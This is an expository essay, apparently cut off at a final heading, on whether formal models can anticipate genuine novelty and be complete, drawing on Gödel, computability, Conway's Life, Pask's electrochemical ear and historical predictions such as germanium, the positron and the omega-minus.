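# Can formal models anticipate genuine novelty, and can a formal model of agency be complete?

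## What do "formal model", "novel" and "complete" mean in this dispute?

A formal model is a description in a fixed vocabulary, with explicit rules, from which consequences follow without further judgement. Examples include Newton's mechanics, the equations of population genetics and any computer program. Scientists use such models to explain past events and forecast future ones. Some biologists, philosophers and cognitive scientists argue that a model contains only the things and relations its author has already conceived, so it cannot anticipate anything genuinely new, however much data or computing power is available. Several of them go further and conclude that no formal model of agency or cognition can be complete.

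*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) gives a recent version of the argument. It holds that an organism must pick out what matters in its surroundings before it can reason about anything, that no set of formal rules fully captures this ability, and that agency and cognition are therefore not fundamentally computational. On this account, algorithms operate in a "small world", the statistician Leonard Savage's term for a problem reduced to a limited list of possibilities. Many replies come from statistics, decision theory and learning theory, where people have long worked with things nobody has yet seen.

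Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides use the same words in different senses. A very small model is enough to distinguish these senses.

### A model with two kinds of weather

Suppose someone labels each day in a town sunny or rainy and writes down how likely each kind of day is to follow the other.

| Today | Chance of sun tomorrow | Chance of rain tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.9 | 0.1 |
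| Rainy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This model's vocabulary consists of the words "sunny" and "rainy", day numbers, and probabilities. Its state space, the set of all situations it can describe, has two members for a single day and 128 (2⁷) for a week. Its rule is the table, together with the assumption that tomorrow's weather depends on today's and on nothing earlier. The consequences follow by arithmetic, so anyone who accepts the rule must accept them. For example, if today is sunny, the chance of sun the day after tomorrow is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86.

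The person who keeps the table can still be surprised. After a sunny day, it might rain for ten days in a row. The chance of that is 0.1 multiplied by 0.5 nine times, or 1 in 5,120. Such a run would be remarkable, but it was already one of the model's possible outcomes, with a probability that could be calculated in advance.

A model can also surprise people through consequences that nobody had worked out. The author of the table may never have asked what share of days is sunny in the long run. If that share is s, then s = 0.9s + 0.5(1 − s), so s is five sixths, whatever the weather was on the first day. A less obvious consequence, which nobody put in by hand, is that a long weather diary from this town would fit the same table if read backwards. So the claim that a model contains only what its author conceived is plainly false about its consequences, though plausible about its vocabulary.

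Then one afternoon it hails. The model gives hail no probability, not even zero. A probability of zero would have been a mistaken forecast about hail, but the model contains no forecast for it. The diary keeper can record the day as rain and lose the difference, leave it blank, or add a third word. Adding a third word expands the table from four entries to nine, and since each row must add up to one, the number of entries someone has to supply rises from two to six. The old table doesn't determine the chance of hail after a sunny day or the weather that follows hail.

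### Novelty inside the space and novelty of the space

The ten days of rain are novelty inside the space, because the model's vocabulary could already describe them even though nobody had seen such a thing before. Hail is novelty of the space, because it can't be described in the model until the vocabulary grows. The test is whether the old words can define the new thing, even if none of them names it. "Drought" isn't in the table either, but "thirty sunny days in a row" defines it well enough, so the town's first drought would be novelty inside the space.

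Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, make much the same distinction, but they divide novelty that falls outside a model into two kinds. They work on artificial life, a field that tries to build systems that keep producing new forms as evolution does. They call novelty within a model "variation", for example a change in the size of a finch's beak or the price of an existing good. "Innovation" changes the model, as when a new species enters an ecosystem or a new product enters an economy. "Emergence" changes the meta-model, the stock of concepts from which people build models, which they compare to the key of a map. Adding hail as a third kind of day would count as innovation. A storm that forms, travels and breaks up would require more than another word in the table, because a list of daily states has no concept of an object that lasts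 and moves.

On this scheme, novelty is always relative to a model. Banzhaf and colleagues accept that the appearance of a species therefore falls outside a model made before it appeared, but not outside a model of the ecosystem as it stands afterwards. Likewise, hail is new relative to the two-word table but routine for a meteorologist.

In *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty*, the pseudonymous writer tsvibt (2023) considers novelty from the perspective of a mind that acquires something new. The new item may stay outside the mind's existing system, like the note "white lumps, cause unknown" in the margin of the weather diary.

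Because novelty is relative in this way, a single failure like the hail shows little about formal models in general. Even if every model misses something, there may be nothing that all models miss. Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. A critic of formal theories who relies only on the weaker claim, that every model misses something, must also claim that people cannot obtain the richer model before the event.

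### What it takes to anticipate something

In the most demanding sense, anticipating hail means having a description of it before it falls. It follows from the definitions alone that the two-word table cannot do this.

A less demanding sense requires only a probability that something new will occur. The keeper of the diary could add a column headed "other" and estimate that it will be needed one day in a thousand. Hail and volcanic ash would both go in that column, with nothing to distinguish them. The estimate may not be justifiable, but it makes sense without a description of what it covers.

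People can also prepare for an event without describing it or estimating its probability. A grower who sets money aside for damage from any cause can recover from hail more easily than a neighbour who has spent everything. Jaeger and colleagues seem to need a sense of "anticipation" closer to this one, because they say that even the simplest organisms anticipate. These organisms must somehow foresee the results of their own actions, yet a bacterium does not name anything. So even a successful argument that no one can use a model to name a new thing in advance would leave open what someone can do with probabilities or preparation.

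### What it takes to be complete

A model is descriptively complete if its vocabulary can express every relevant phenomenon. Which phenomena are relevant depends on what the model is used for. A weather table that lists only "sunny" and "rainy" may be complete for an umbrella seller, but it would be inadequate for a fruit grower.

A formal system is deductively complete if it proves every truth that its language can express. Logicians usually avoid the word "truth" and say that, for every statement in the language, the system proves either the statement or its negation.

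A model is predictively complete if it determines everything the modelled system will do and lets someone compute it. The weather table is not predictively complete, even for a town without hail, because it determines only the chance of rain on Tuesday, not whether it rains.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which comes up constantly in this dispute, concerns only deductive completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, it applies to formal systems, meaning sets of axioms and rules of inference for which a mechanical procedure can check whether something is an axiom and whether a rule applies. If such a system is consistent, so that it never proves both a statement and its negation, and is strong enough for a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, then its language contains a statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove.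 Adding that statement as a new axiom creates a larger system that meets the same conditions and so has an undecided statement of its own. The theorem does not establish that some truths are beyond all proof, since a statement that one system leaves undecided is trivially provable in another that takes it as an axiom.

The undecided statement is about whole numbers and can be expressed in the system's own language, so nothing in the theorem corresponds to hail. A theory can also be deductively complete without being descriptively complete. Alfred Tarski showed that the elementary theory of Euclidean geometry is deductively complete and that a mechanical procedure can decide every statement in it, but its language cannot express the statement that it rained.

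At one point, Jaeger and colleagues recall that Gödel defeated the attempt to put mathematics on a complete formal footing, then ask whether it is any surprise that the large world we live in resists formalization too. This may be a suggestive analogy, but it fails as an inference because it moves from statements that a system can express but not settle to features of the world that a system cannot express. Their main argument depends on other premises, about the impossibility of listing in advance what might be relevant. Philosophers have also used Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds surpass machines, which is a separate and much disputed matter.

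### Computing a thing and being a computation

A function is computable if a Turing machine could carry out some finite step-by-step procedure that gives the right output for every input. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of instructions. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, point out that a "computer" was then a person who calculated by following instructions, and that Turing's machine was meant to do the same job. The number π is computable although its digits never end, because a short program can produce as many of them as anyone wants. Some functions are not computable. For example, no program can correctly report, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop.

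The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can work out anything a person could work out by a mechanical procedure. Nobody can prove it, because "mechanical procedure" in the everyday sense has no formal definition. The evidence for it is that every general model of computation so far can compute the same functions.

A model can describe a system perfectly and still be predictively incomplete, because some questions about the system are uncomputable. For a running program, someone can write down every state it may be in and the exact rule for the next step, and can find its state after a million steps by running it. But no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands distinguish this unpredictability in principle from the ordinary kind, where the forecaster merely lacks information. They also caution that proofs of undecidability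 in physics rely on some form of infinity, such as unlimited precision, so they hold for physical models but may not hold for the world.

Simulating a process is also different from claiming that the process is a computation. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands give the example of the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates a steam engine. An engineer can model its motion as a series of calculations, but most people would agree that the governor calculates nothing and just moves as it was built to. Saying that the governor can be modelled is a claim about what people can know and write down, whereas saying that it computes is a claim about what the governor is.

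Jaeger and colleagues make the same distinction and call ignoring it a fallacy. Their thesis that agency is not computational could therefore mean two things. The weaker claim is that an organism doesn't run an algorithm, just as the governor doesn't, though a good enough program might still reproduce everything it does. The stronger claim is that no program could reproduce all of its behaviour. They assert the stronger claim, saying that simulation can mimic parts of the process but always leaves out some meaning. Only the stronger claim bears on whether a model of agency can be complete.

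### Agency, and the two questions

As a working definition, agency is the capacity to act on one's surroundings toward goals, but the parties specify it very differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard view among philosophers explains action through intention, and intention through the agent's mental states, though some philosophers hold that beings without intentions can be agents too. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their artificial intelligence textbook, define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors, which includes thermostats.

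In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde collected these and other definitions and found most of them too loose, because they rely on words such as "goal" and "action" that themselves need explaining. They set three conditions: an agent distinguishes itself from its surroundings without an observer having to draw the line, it is a source of activity rather than only undergoing what happens to it, and it regulates that activity by some norm. They take simple living cells as their model case but do not restrict agency to organisms. Jaeger and colleagues do restrict it, defining natural agency as the capability of a living system to start actions according to its own internal norms. Their definition excludes machines whatever they can do, so the claim that machines lack natural agency is not evidence that formal models fail.

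Suppose people fix a formal model, or a procedure for building models, at some date, and something later happens that the model's vocabulary could not express. The question about novelty is whether they could have had a richer vocabulary in time to name it. If not, could they still have given a sound probability that something new would occur, or prepared to respond?

Asking whether a formal model of agency can be complete requires a definition of "agent" and a stated purpose, because these determine what counts as relevant. The question then has three parts: whether a formal model can express every relevant feature of such agents, whether it can prove every truth about them that its language can express, and whether it determines everything they will do and lets someone compute it.

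## Why might a formal theory be unable to anticipate anything new?

The general argument does not depend on any facts about organisms or minds. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A formal theory has a fixed stock of primitives, the basic terms that it uses without defining them.
2. The theory's axioms and rules already contain all its theorems.
3. Genuine novelty requires new primitives.
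4. Therefore no formal theory can anticipate genuine novelty.

The premise about theorems means that no derivation, however long, can produce a primitive that nobody put in. This follows from ordinary logic. If the axioms never mention a term, whatever follows from them about that term also follows about any other term of the same kind. Suppose the keeper of the weather diary adds the word "hail" to the language of the table, but no rule about it. It then follows that tomorrow it will either hail or not hail, and the same would follow for any other weather word added without a rule.

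Groß and McMullin (2002) write in *The Creation of Novelty in Artificial Chemistries* that a computer model seems at first unable to get outside the world its modeller created, because it is only an algorithm. They then question this impression, since scientists often assume that nature runs on a few simple laws at the most basic level, yet nature seems to produce new things all the time.

### What follows from the rules of Life

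Conway's Game of Life has a tiny vocabulary, consisting of an endless square grid in which each cell is either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and all other cells die or stay dead. According to Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life*, the game first appeared in Martin Gardner's Scientific American column in October 1970. Gardner reported that the mathematician John Conway had looked for rules under which patterns would seem to grow without limit, but nobody could easily prove it.

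A spaceship is a pattern that reappears in a different place after a number of steps, and a knightship is one that moves two cells in one direction for every cell in the other, like a knight in chess. Dave Greene built the first true knightship in 2010 by adapting an earlier self-copying pattern. It takes 35,567,490 steps to move 8,192 cells one way and 4,096 the other. Enthusiasts also wanted an elementary knightship, roughly a compact one that a search program finds whole. Adam Goucher found the first, called Sir Robin, on 6 March 2018. It has 282 live cells and moves two cells one way and one the other every six steps.

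The rules of 1970 already determined that this pattern was a knightship. Anyone who had drawn it then could have confirmed this by working out six steps with a pencil, but nobody knew which pattern to draw. It has 282 live cells, and even a box of only 282 cells has 2²⁸² possible patterns, or about 8 × 10⁸⁴, which is far too many to try. In *A rather satisfying winter*, Goucher describes his idea of combining a search program by David Eppstein, which builds a pattern row by row and backtracks when it gets stuck, with Tomas Rokicki's technique of extending partial patterns. One of Rokicki's fragments made up about 62% of the finished ship.

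General facts about the game took even longer to establish. An oscillator is a pattern that returns to its starting state after a fixed number of steps, called its period. Players had long conjectured that Life has oscillators of every period, and *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (2023) completed the proof.

A theory's rules do contain its theorems, but the theory can still surprise people, as the weather table did, because people can have the rules without knowing what follows from them. For some programs, they can never work out everything that follows. Groß and McMullin distinguish simulations whose agents choose among behaviours that the programmer wrote from simulations whose agents each carry a general-purpose computer and a program that can change. The programmer cannot conceive of everything the second kind of agent might do, and no general method can predict it, for the same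 reason that no general method can tell whether a program will stop.

Critics can fairly reply that players could describe an elementary knightship long before they found one. A member of the forum thread *Elementary knightship* greeted it as "One of the holy grails of Life", which suggests that people already had some idea of what they were looking for. In the terms used earlier, the knightship was novelty inside the space, so the example does not affect the claim about primitives.

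That claim is also ambiguous. Conway's rules do not mention spaceships, and someone had to notice that certain patterns travel before the word was useful. Banzhaf and colleagues use "emergence" for novelty that changes the set of concepts, and they list large-scale patterns in cellular automata, the family of grid systems that includes Life, as possible examples. Yet "cell", "alive" and "step" are enough to define a spaceship exactly. Groß and McMullin help to explain why a spaceship can seem both new and already covered by the game's basic terms. A complete list of live cells fully describes the state of the game, but an observer needs to summarise the list to tell whether anything interesting has happened.

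The argument needs novelty of the space, so a "new primitive" has to be something that no combination of the old primitives can define, rather than just a new word. The conclusion is then true by definition, as it was for hail and the two-word table, but critics still have to show that the world produces such things. Someone who takes particles and forces as the primitives could say that every bird and every bank is a combination of them. Critics answer that physics has no terms for what a thing is for, and Stuart Kauffman and Andrea Roli base their argument about future uses on this.

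### New combinations and new observables

Peter Cariani (1997), in *L’émergence de nouveaux signaux primitifs dans les systèmes neuronaux*, distinguishes two ways new things arise. In combinatoric emergence, existing elements combine in new ways, as when someone writes a new string of letters. In creative emergence, new kinds of element appear, as when someone adds a letter to the alphabet.

Cariani distinguishes recombination from the creation of new primitives by what an observer must do to keep predicting a system. If the observer can keep using the same measured quantities, the system has only recombined its elements. If the predictions fail until the observer adds an independent observable, a measurable quantity that the others do not determine, the system has created a new primitive and the observer's model has gained a dimension. He calls this "emergence relative to a model".

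Formalists can easily answer the alphabet example, because combinations of existing symbols can represent new letters, as Morse code represents the whole alphabet with dots, dashes and gaps. Missing measurements are harder to replace. Suppose a machine sorts coins by weight and diameter, and two coins match on both, but only one is magnetic. Any calculation from weight and diameter gives the same answer for both coins. Cariani (1998) makes this point about machines that learn to classify. If the designer leaves out a feature that carries necessary information, no computation on the other features will supply it.

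This is a real limit on derivation, but only for a system that cannot take new measurements. Cariani himself describes how a Geiger counter turns radiation, which people cannot sense, into clicks they can hear. The listener can now detect radiation with the same ears as before. A program that controls instruments could gain observables in the same way, and Cariani suggests that a device might build such instruments for itself.

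Counting dimensions is also a poor measure of creativity unless the observer's model is specified carefully. Groß and McMullin imagine a simulation with a single agent that only makes copies of itself. Each copy adds its own variables, so the number of dimensions keeps growing, but they would not call this interesting novelty. Cariani could reply that an observer whose model allows for any number of copies needs no new kind of observable. That seems right, but then whether the simulation counts as creative depends on how the observer wrote the model.

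### Gordon Pask's ear

Cariani's example of a device that created its own observable is an electrochemical "ear". Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), grew it in the late 1950s. As Bird and Di Paolo describe in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, Pask put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current through them. Threads of iron tended to form where the most current flowed. Because the threads conducted better than the solution, later current tended to follow them, while threads that carried no current dissolved. The dish also had a simple kind of memory. If Pask redistributed the current and later restored the original pattern, the network tended to regrow its earlier shape. It regrew faster if that shape had been stable for longer.

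In 1956 or 1957, Pask and his collaborator Stafford Beer tried to get the dish to respond to sound. They measured its electrical response and rewarded it with extra current, which gave the threads more capacity to grow but did not dictate their form. They lowered a microphone from a window to pick up the dawn traffic in Baker Street, and Beer later recalled Pask saying, "It's growing an ear." In further experiments, Pask reported a network that responded to a 50 Hz tone and, after more training, could distinguish it from a 100 Hz tone. He also reported networks that detected magnetism or differences in acidity.

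The evidence for this is thin. Beer could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the dish, and Bird and Di Paolo lacked clear information about the experimental details and knew of no independent replication. Cariani says the device found its own criteria of relevance only "in an extremely limited way".

Even if the experiments went as Pask and Beer described, whether the ear was new depends on the observer's model. Someone who recorded only the electrodes and currents would have had to start measuring sound to predict how the trained dish would behave. But Beer recalled that Pask had reasoned beforehand that sound waves could in principle affect the cell because it was liquid. Pask had no design for the sensor, but he could describe what it would detect, so for him the ear was novelty inside the space.

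The dish still shows how a physical object differs from a simulation of it. Vibrations, temperature and magnetic fields affect real threads whether or not anyone has listed them. Simulated threads respond to a magnet only if the programmer has included magnetism or something that gives rise to it. Threads in a simulation of all the relevant physics would respond to all these effects, but its author would have to know the physics first. Engineers have since evolved electronic circuits that exploit physical effects the engineers had not planned to use.

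### A second model for changes to the first

A formal theory has fixed primitives at any one time, but people replace theories. Formalists point out that a second model, or meta-model, can describe how the first one changes. For Banzhaf and colleagues, an innovation changes the model but still fits the meta-model. For example, if the meta-model contains the concept "species", someone can expect new species without knowing which ones will appear. Their own meta-model also contains levels, so someone using it can expect entities to combine into larger ones, as cells combine into animals and animals into societies, without knowing what the larger ones will be. They count the first entity at a new level as emergence and later kinds at that level as innovations.

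Banzhaf and colleagues acknowledge that whether a change counts as a variation or an innovation depends partly on how the modeller records it. When a species dies out, the modeller can keep it in the model with a population of zero, which makes the extinction a variation, or delete it, which makes the extinction an innovation.

Creativity researchers use a similar idea. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished exploring a space of ideas, such as the pieces a composer could write in a given style, from transforming the space by changing its rules. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins recast transformation as exploration one level up, where a system searches through possible sets of rules instead of the pieces that one set allows. In his framework, the search takes place in a universe that contains every possible concept from the start.

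Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024), in *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, use formal learning theory, which studies what a learner could infer from unlimited examples. They imagine a customer in a record shop who names every song in a genre called "grey music" while the shop assistant guesses the genre's rules. Each guess corresponds to a computer program that picks out a set of songs. The assistant succeeds if he eventually reaches a correct guess and never changes it again, though he may go through any number of rule sets first and can never be certain that he has succeeded. They also argue that novelty is neither necessary nor sufficient for transformational creativity in general, so a learner can encounter something new without changing its rules, or change its rules without encountering anything new.

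These accounts show that a formal system can change its working rules. But in the record shop, every song is a string of symbols from an alphabet that the theorist chose beforehand. If the echo of the room makes music "grey" and the notation leaves it out, no set of rules for those strings will capture the genre. Critics can therefore say that the second model only moves the problem up a level, because something may fall outside its primitives too, and a third model would face the same objection.

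For notation, this regress stops quickly. A string of zeros and ones can encode any finite description in any finite vocabulary, and one universal computer can run every program. The same language can express a program that changes models and a program that changes that program. Banzhaf and colleagues likewise see no need for a separate concept of a meta-meta-model, since a model can itself serve as a meta-model. They also point out a physical limit on levels. If m entities combine into one at each level, without sharing parts, an entity at level k contains mᵏ basic ones. With m = 10, a single entity at level 80 would need about as many atoms as the observable universe contains, on common estimates.

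However, a universal notation is not enough to identify which description to use. The possible strings of zeros and ones include an excellent account of hail, but also every false account and a vast amount of nonsense. A notation can contain a description that nobody has picked out, just as the rules of Life contained Sir Robin for decades before anyone knew of it. Connecting the symbols to the world also takes measurement, and nobody can guarantee that a given list of measurements includes everything that will matter. So the second model counters the claim that formal systems cannot represent a change of vocabulary, but they may still fail to find the right vocabulary in time.

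People have the same difficulty. Someone who has never conceived of hail cannot name it in advance, and human senses cannot register radiation, so people miss it until someone builds a detector. Critics who conclude that people can anticipate what no formal theory can must also assume that people extend their concepts in a way no rules could reproduce, and the general argument does not support that assumption.

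### Popper on predicting knowledge

In the preface to The Poverty of Historicism (1957), Karl Popper argued against the idea that social scientists could discover the laws governing the course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no person or machine can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. So nobody can predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on that growth. Banzhaf and colleagues cite a related argument of Popper's about an "open universe". Living systems act partly on their models of the world, which are always imperfect, and this makes their behaviour harder to determine.

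It is logically impossible to know tomorrow's discovery today, because if someone can state it now and has good grounds for believing it, it is already known and nobody can discover it tomorrow. Popper made the stronger claim that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. This is one of several proposed limits on self-prediction.

Someone can forecast that a discovery will occur, even though the logical point rules out stating its content early. In Life, for example, David Buckingham had found a way to build oscillators of every period above a certain bound, and at the turn of the millennium, according to *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic*, only twelve periods had no known oscillator, the smallest of which was 19. Anyone who could have written down a period-19 oscillator then would already have discovered it. But someone could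 reasonably, and correctly, have forecast that enthusiasts would find one, given how many other periods they had covered.

Popper accepted that social scientists could predict that certain developments would occur under certain conditions. Forecasters can also sometimes state what a discovery will have to achieve. Before anyone had found an oscillator of period 19, people knew that it would have to return to its starting pattern after 19 steps and no sooner, because they could state the problem in existing vocabulary.

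## Have formal theories predicted things that nobody had conceived?

Players of Conway's Game of Life could say what a period-19 oscillator had to do before they knew what one looked like. Scientists have sometimes gone further, using a formal theory to describe a new kind of thing in detail before anyone had knowingly observed it. The usual examples are a chemical element, the first antimatter particle and a heavy relative of the proton. How much they count against the general argument depends on how far each prediction went beyond what its author had put into the theory.

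### Eka-silicon

In 1869 Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight so that elements with similar chemistry fell into the same group. He had to leave gaps to keep the groups intact, and he predicted that unknown elements would fill them. He called the missing element below silicon eka-silicon, using the Sanskrit word for "one".

Mendeleev estimated the missing element's properties from those of its neighbours. A rough version of the calculation averages the atomic weights of silicon above it (28), tin below it (118), arsenic on one side (75), and another missing element on the other side, for which he estimated 68. The result is 72.25, and he predicted 72. He also predicted a density of 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre and a liquid chloride that would boil below 100 °C.

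In 1886 Clemens Winkler isolated germanium from a silver ore. He measured an atomic weight of 72.32 (modern figure 72.63) and a density of about 5.47 (modern figure 5.32), and found that its chloride boiled at 86 °C. Winkler first took the new element for a missing one related to antimony, and later accepted that it was eka-silicon.

The table gave Mendeleev the missing element's position and neighbours, but he had to decide to leave a gap instead of closing it up, and to assume that properties change smoothly from one place to the next. Germanium was clearly a novelty inside the space of what chemists could already describe, since they had the words "element", "atomic weight" and "density" and needed only new values for them.

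Mendeleev had not predicted argon, which Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay announced in 1894. It formed no compounds and belonged to none of his groups, and Mendeleev suggested that it might be a form of nitrogen with three atoms per molecule. Chemists eventually added a whole column to the table for argon and its relatives. Nobody could have inferred this column from the table's gaps, which showed only where elements were missing from known columns.

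Chemists also used the periodic table to propose elements that do not exist. Atomic weight put nickel before cobalt, but their chemistry suggested the opposite order. In the late nineteenth century, Gerhard Krüss and F. W. Schmidt proposed an extra element, gnomium, to resolve the conflict. Ordering the elements by atomic number, the electric charge of the nucleus, later resolved it, but nobody could measure atomic number at the time. In Cariani's terms, the table needed another observable.

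### The positron

In 1928 Paul Dirac published an equation for the electron that combined quantum mechanics with special relativity. In relativity, energy E, momentum p and mass m satisfy E² = p² + m², in units where the speed of light is 1, so E can be the positive or the negative square root. CERN's *Dirac's equation predicts antiparticles* compares this to x² = 4, which has the solutions 2 and −2. Physicists would ordinarily discard a negative energy as meaningless, but in quantum mechanics they could not safely do so, because an ordinary electron might drop into a negative-energy state.

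In 1930, Dirac tried to solve this problem by supposing that electrons already fill almost all of those states. No two electrons can share a state, so ordinary electrons would have nowhere to drop. Nobody would notice a uniform sea of such electrons, but an empty place in it, a "hole", would look like a particle with positive energy and positive charge. Dirac suggested that the holes were protons. He knew that protons were much too heavy, according to *Who discovered positron annihilation?* (2018), but they were the only positively charged particles then known. According to the encyclopedia entry *Dirac, Paul*, he also liked the prospect of building all matter from one fundamental entity, which he called "the dream of philosophers".

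Dirac's theory did not allow holes to be protons. Hermann Weyl showed that a hole must have exactly the mass of an electron, and a proton has nearly 2,000 times that. Robert Oppenheimer and others calculated that electrons and holes would destroy each other so readily that ordinary atoms could not last. Dirac (1931), in *Quantised Singularities in the Electromagnetic Field*, therefore stopped identifying holes with protons and predicted "a new kind of particle, unknown to experimental physics", with the electron's mass and the opposite charge. He called it the anti-electron and added that protons should presumably have counterparts too.

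Carl Anderson found the particle in 1932, in a photograph of tracks in a cloud chamber. According to *Antinuclei in Heavy-Ion Collisions* (2018), it entered a lead plate 0.6 cm thick with an energy of 63 MeV (million electronvolts) and left with 23 MeV. The energy loss showed which way it was travelling, and the bend of its path in a magnetic field then gave the sign of its charge. Anderson ruled out a proton on grounds of mass and energy.

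This case is the strongest counterexample to the idea that people can get out of a theory only what its author had conceived. Dirac thought that holes were protons, but the consequences of his own theory contradicted him. Evidence also played a part, because the known mass of the proton and the stability of hydrogen ruled out his first interpretation. *P.A.M. Dirac and the Discovery of Quantum Mechanics* therefore slightly overstates the case when it describes the prediction as resting purely on faith in theory, on the grounds that no evidence called for antiparticles.

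But Dirac needed more than his equation to predict the positron. *Diagnosing Disagreements* (2019) quotes the philosopher Thomas Pashby's point that electrons also had to fill the negative-energy states before the holes would behave like reasonable particles. Niels Bohr looked at the same negative-energy solutions and concluded that familiar concepts were breaking down. Dirac proposed that a sea of electrons filled these states, an idea physicists later abandoned. In *Dirac's Prediction of the Positron* (2012), Pashby treats this as an awkward case for philosophers who think that successful predictions come from the parts of a theory that later theories keep.

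Physicists in 1928 already had the words to describe the positron completely, as a particle with the mass of an electron and the opposite charge, so it too was novelty inside the space. It shows that something can be inside the space, and even follow from the theory, while the theory's author mistakes it for something else.

Dirac's 1931 paper contained a second prediction. He showed that quantum mechanics permits isolated magnetic poles, a north without a south, and wrote that "one would be surprised if Nature had made no use of it". Nobody has confirmed that such a pole exists. Arthur Eddington, who refereed the paper, recommended publication, though he thought its new part was unlikely to lead anywhere.

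### The omega-minus

In the 1950s, physicists studying cosmic rays kept finding particles that lived longer than expected, and they introduced a new quantity, strangeness, to classify them. In 1961, Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman independently proposed that such particles come in families whose sizes follow from a mathematical symmetry called SU(3). The possible sizes include 1, 8, 10 and 27, and each family has a fixed pattern of charge and strangeness.

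Cheng recounts in *On the prediction of the Omega minus baryon* that by the summer of 1962 experimenters knew of nine heavy particles with a spin of 3/2. Four had strangeness 0, three had −1 and two had −2. They could belong to a family of 10 or a family of 27, but the larger family would also contain particles with strangeness +1, which experimenters had looked for and not found. That left the family of 10, which forms a triangle with rows of four, three, two and one, and the nine known particles filled every place except the tip.

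The particle's position at the tip fixed its strangeness at −3 and its charge at −1. Gell-Mann predicted its mass with a formula that gives equal steps between rows in this family. The known rows had masses near 1,232, 1,385 and 1,530 MeV, so adding another step of about 150 gave roughly 1,680 (*70 Years of Hyperon Spectroscopy*, 2025). He also told experimenters how to produce the particle, by firing kaons at protons, and what it would decay into. A team at Brookhaven found it in 1964 and measured its mass as 1,686 ± 12 MeV. The modern value is 1,672 MeV. Yehuda Eisenberg had probably recorded an omega-minus in cosmic rays in 1954, but nobody then had a scheme to place it in.

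Sheldon Glashow and J. J. Sakurai had published the same prediction earlier. In *From Sakata Model to Goldberg-Ne'eman Quarks and Nambu QCD Phenomenology*, Harry Lipkin recalls asking Sakurai why they never claimed credit. Sakurai replied that the paper embarrassed them, because they had put numbers into the mass formula without noticing that it reduced to equal steps in mass. So once someone had chosen the family and the formula, making the prediction took very little insight and did not require knowing why the formula worked. Physicists did not understand why it worked until decades later, according to *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019).

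Physicists chose the symmetry, judged which family the nine known particles belonged to, and decided that the empty place in it represented a real particle. The formalism supplied nearly all of that particle's description. Like germanium, the omega-minus was a new discovery that fit within an existing formal space, and *Classifying chemical elements and particles*, by Maurice Kibler, calls it another example of the "eka-process". The concept of strangeness, however, was introduced only after surprising observations.

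### Did the mathematics anticipate the particle?

Philosophers disagree about what justified the belief that something real would fill the empty place in the theory. Mark Steiner argued in *The Applicability of Mathematics as a Philosophical Problem* (1998) that physicists have made great discoveries by following analogies that exist only in the mathematics. He found this as odd as expecting the rules of chess to match those of the solar system. He concluded that the universe looks "user friendly" to human minds, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nature is indifferent to them.

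Sorin Bangu (2008) compared the prediction of the omega-minus with that of Neptune. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, so they had an anomaly to explain and a physical interaction to calculate from. Physicists derived their description of the omega-minus from its place in a diagram. Bangu thought their inference therefore needed an extra premise, the "reification principle": if one element of a formalism stands for something physical, then a formally similar element does too. He could find no justification for this principle and knew that it sometimes fails, but thought the prediction depended on it. He advised scientists to be opportunists about method.

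The principle that whatever appears in a theory's mathematics also exists physically can fail badly, and Ginammi (2016) gives an example in *Avoiding Reification*. To work out how a three-dimensional magnet behaves, physicists sometimes treat the number of dimensions as a continuous variable, but they don't expect to find a magnet with three and a half dimensions. On Ginammi's account, the physicists who predicted a tenth particle from an empty place in their scheme made three guesses, any of which could have been wrong. They guessed that the empty place represented something, that it represented the same kind of thing as the other nine places, and that experimenters would find it. If experimenters had found nothing, the scheme could still have described the nine known particles, with one place left unfilled.

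Julien Tricard (2023) objected that this does not fit what physicists did. They rejected the family of 27 because some of its places stayed empty, so they can't have regarded empty places as harmless. Cheng partly agrees with both sides. He argues that the symmetry set out what was possible under the model, and that physicists wanted a prediction to test a model they did not yet trust. The rival Sakata model did not allow for the omega-minus. Gell-Mann had made the same kind of inference before, when he predicted the eighth member of a family of mesons, and experimenters soon found it.

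Cheng thinks such inferences are sound when evidence prompted the symmetry. He contrasts these cases with supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner. Theorists developed it largely to get around a theorem about which symmetries are possible, and the Large Hadron Collider has found none of the partners.

Ginammi seems right that people can make a good prediction without believing that every piece of the mathematics is physically real. But "hypothesis generator", his term for a model used in this way, is too weak for a method that predicted a mass to within about half a per cent. Whether the credit goes to the mathematics or to its users makes little difference to the general argument. These cases refute critics who claim that a formal theory cannot yield a description of something nobody has conceived, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that the description will use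 the theory's existing terms.

The dispute leaves open whether a formal procedure could also have made the judgements, trusting the empty place in the triangle and ignoring the magnet with three and a half dimensions. People made those judgements in the historical cases, but the cases contain no evidence that rules could not do the same. These cases are also the famous successes. A fair estimate of the method's reliability would have to include gnomium, as well as the magnetic poles and partners that have not been found.

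### Theories that nobody thought of
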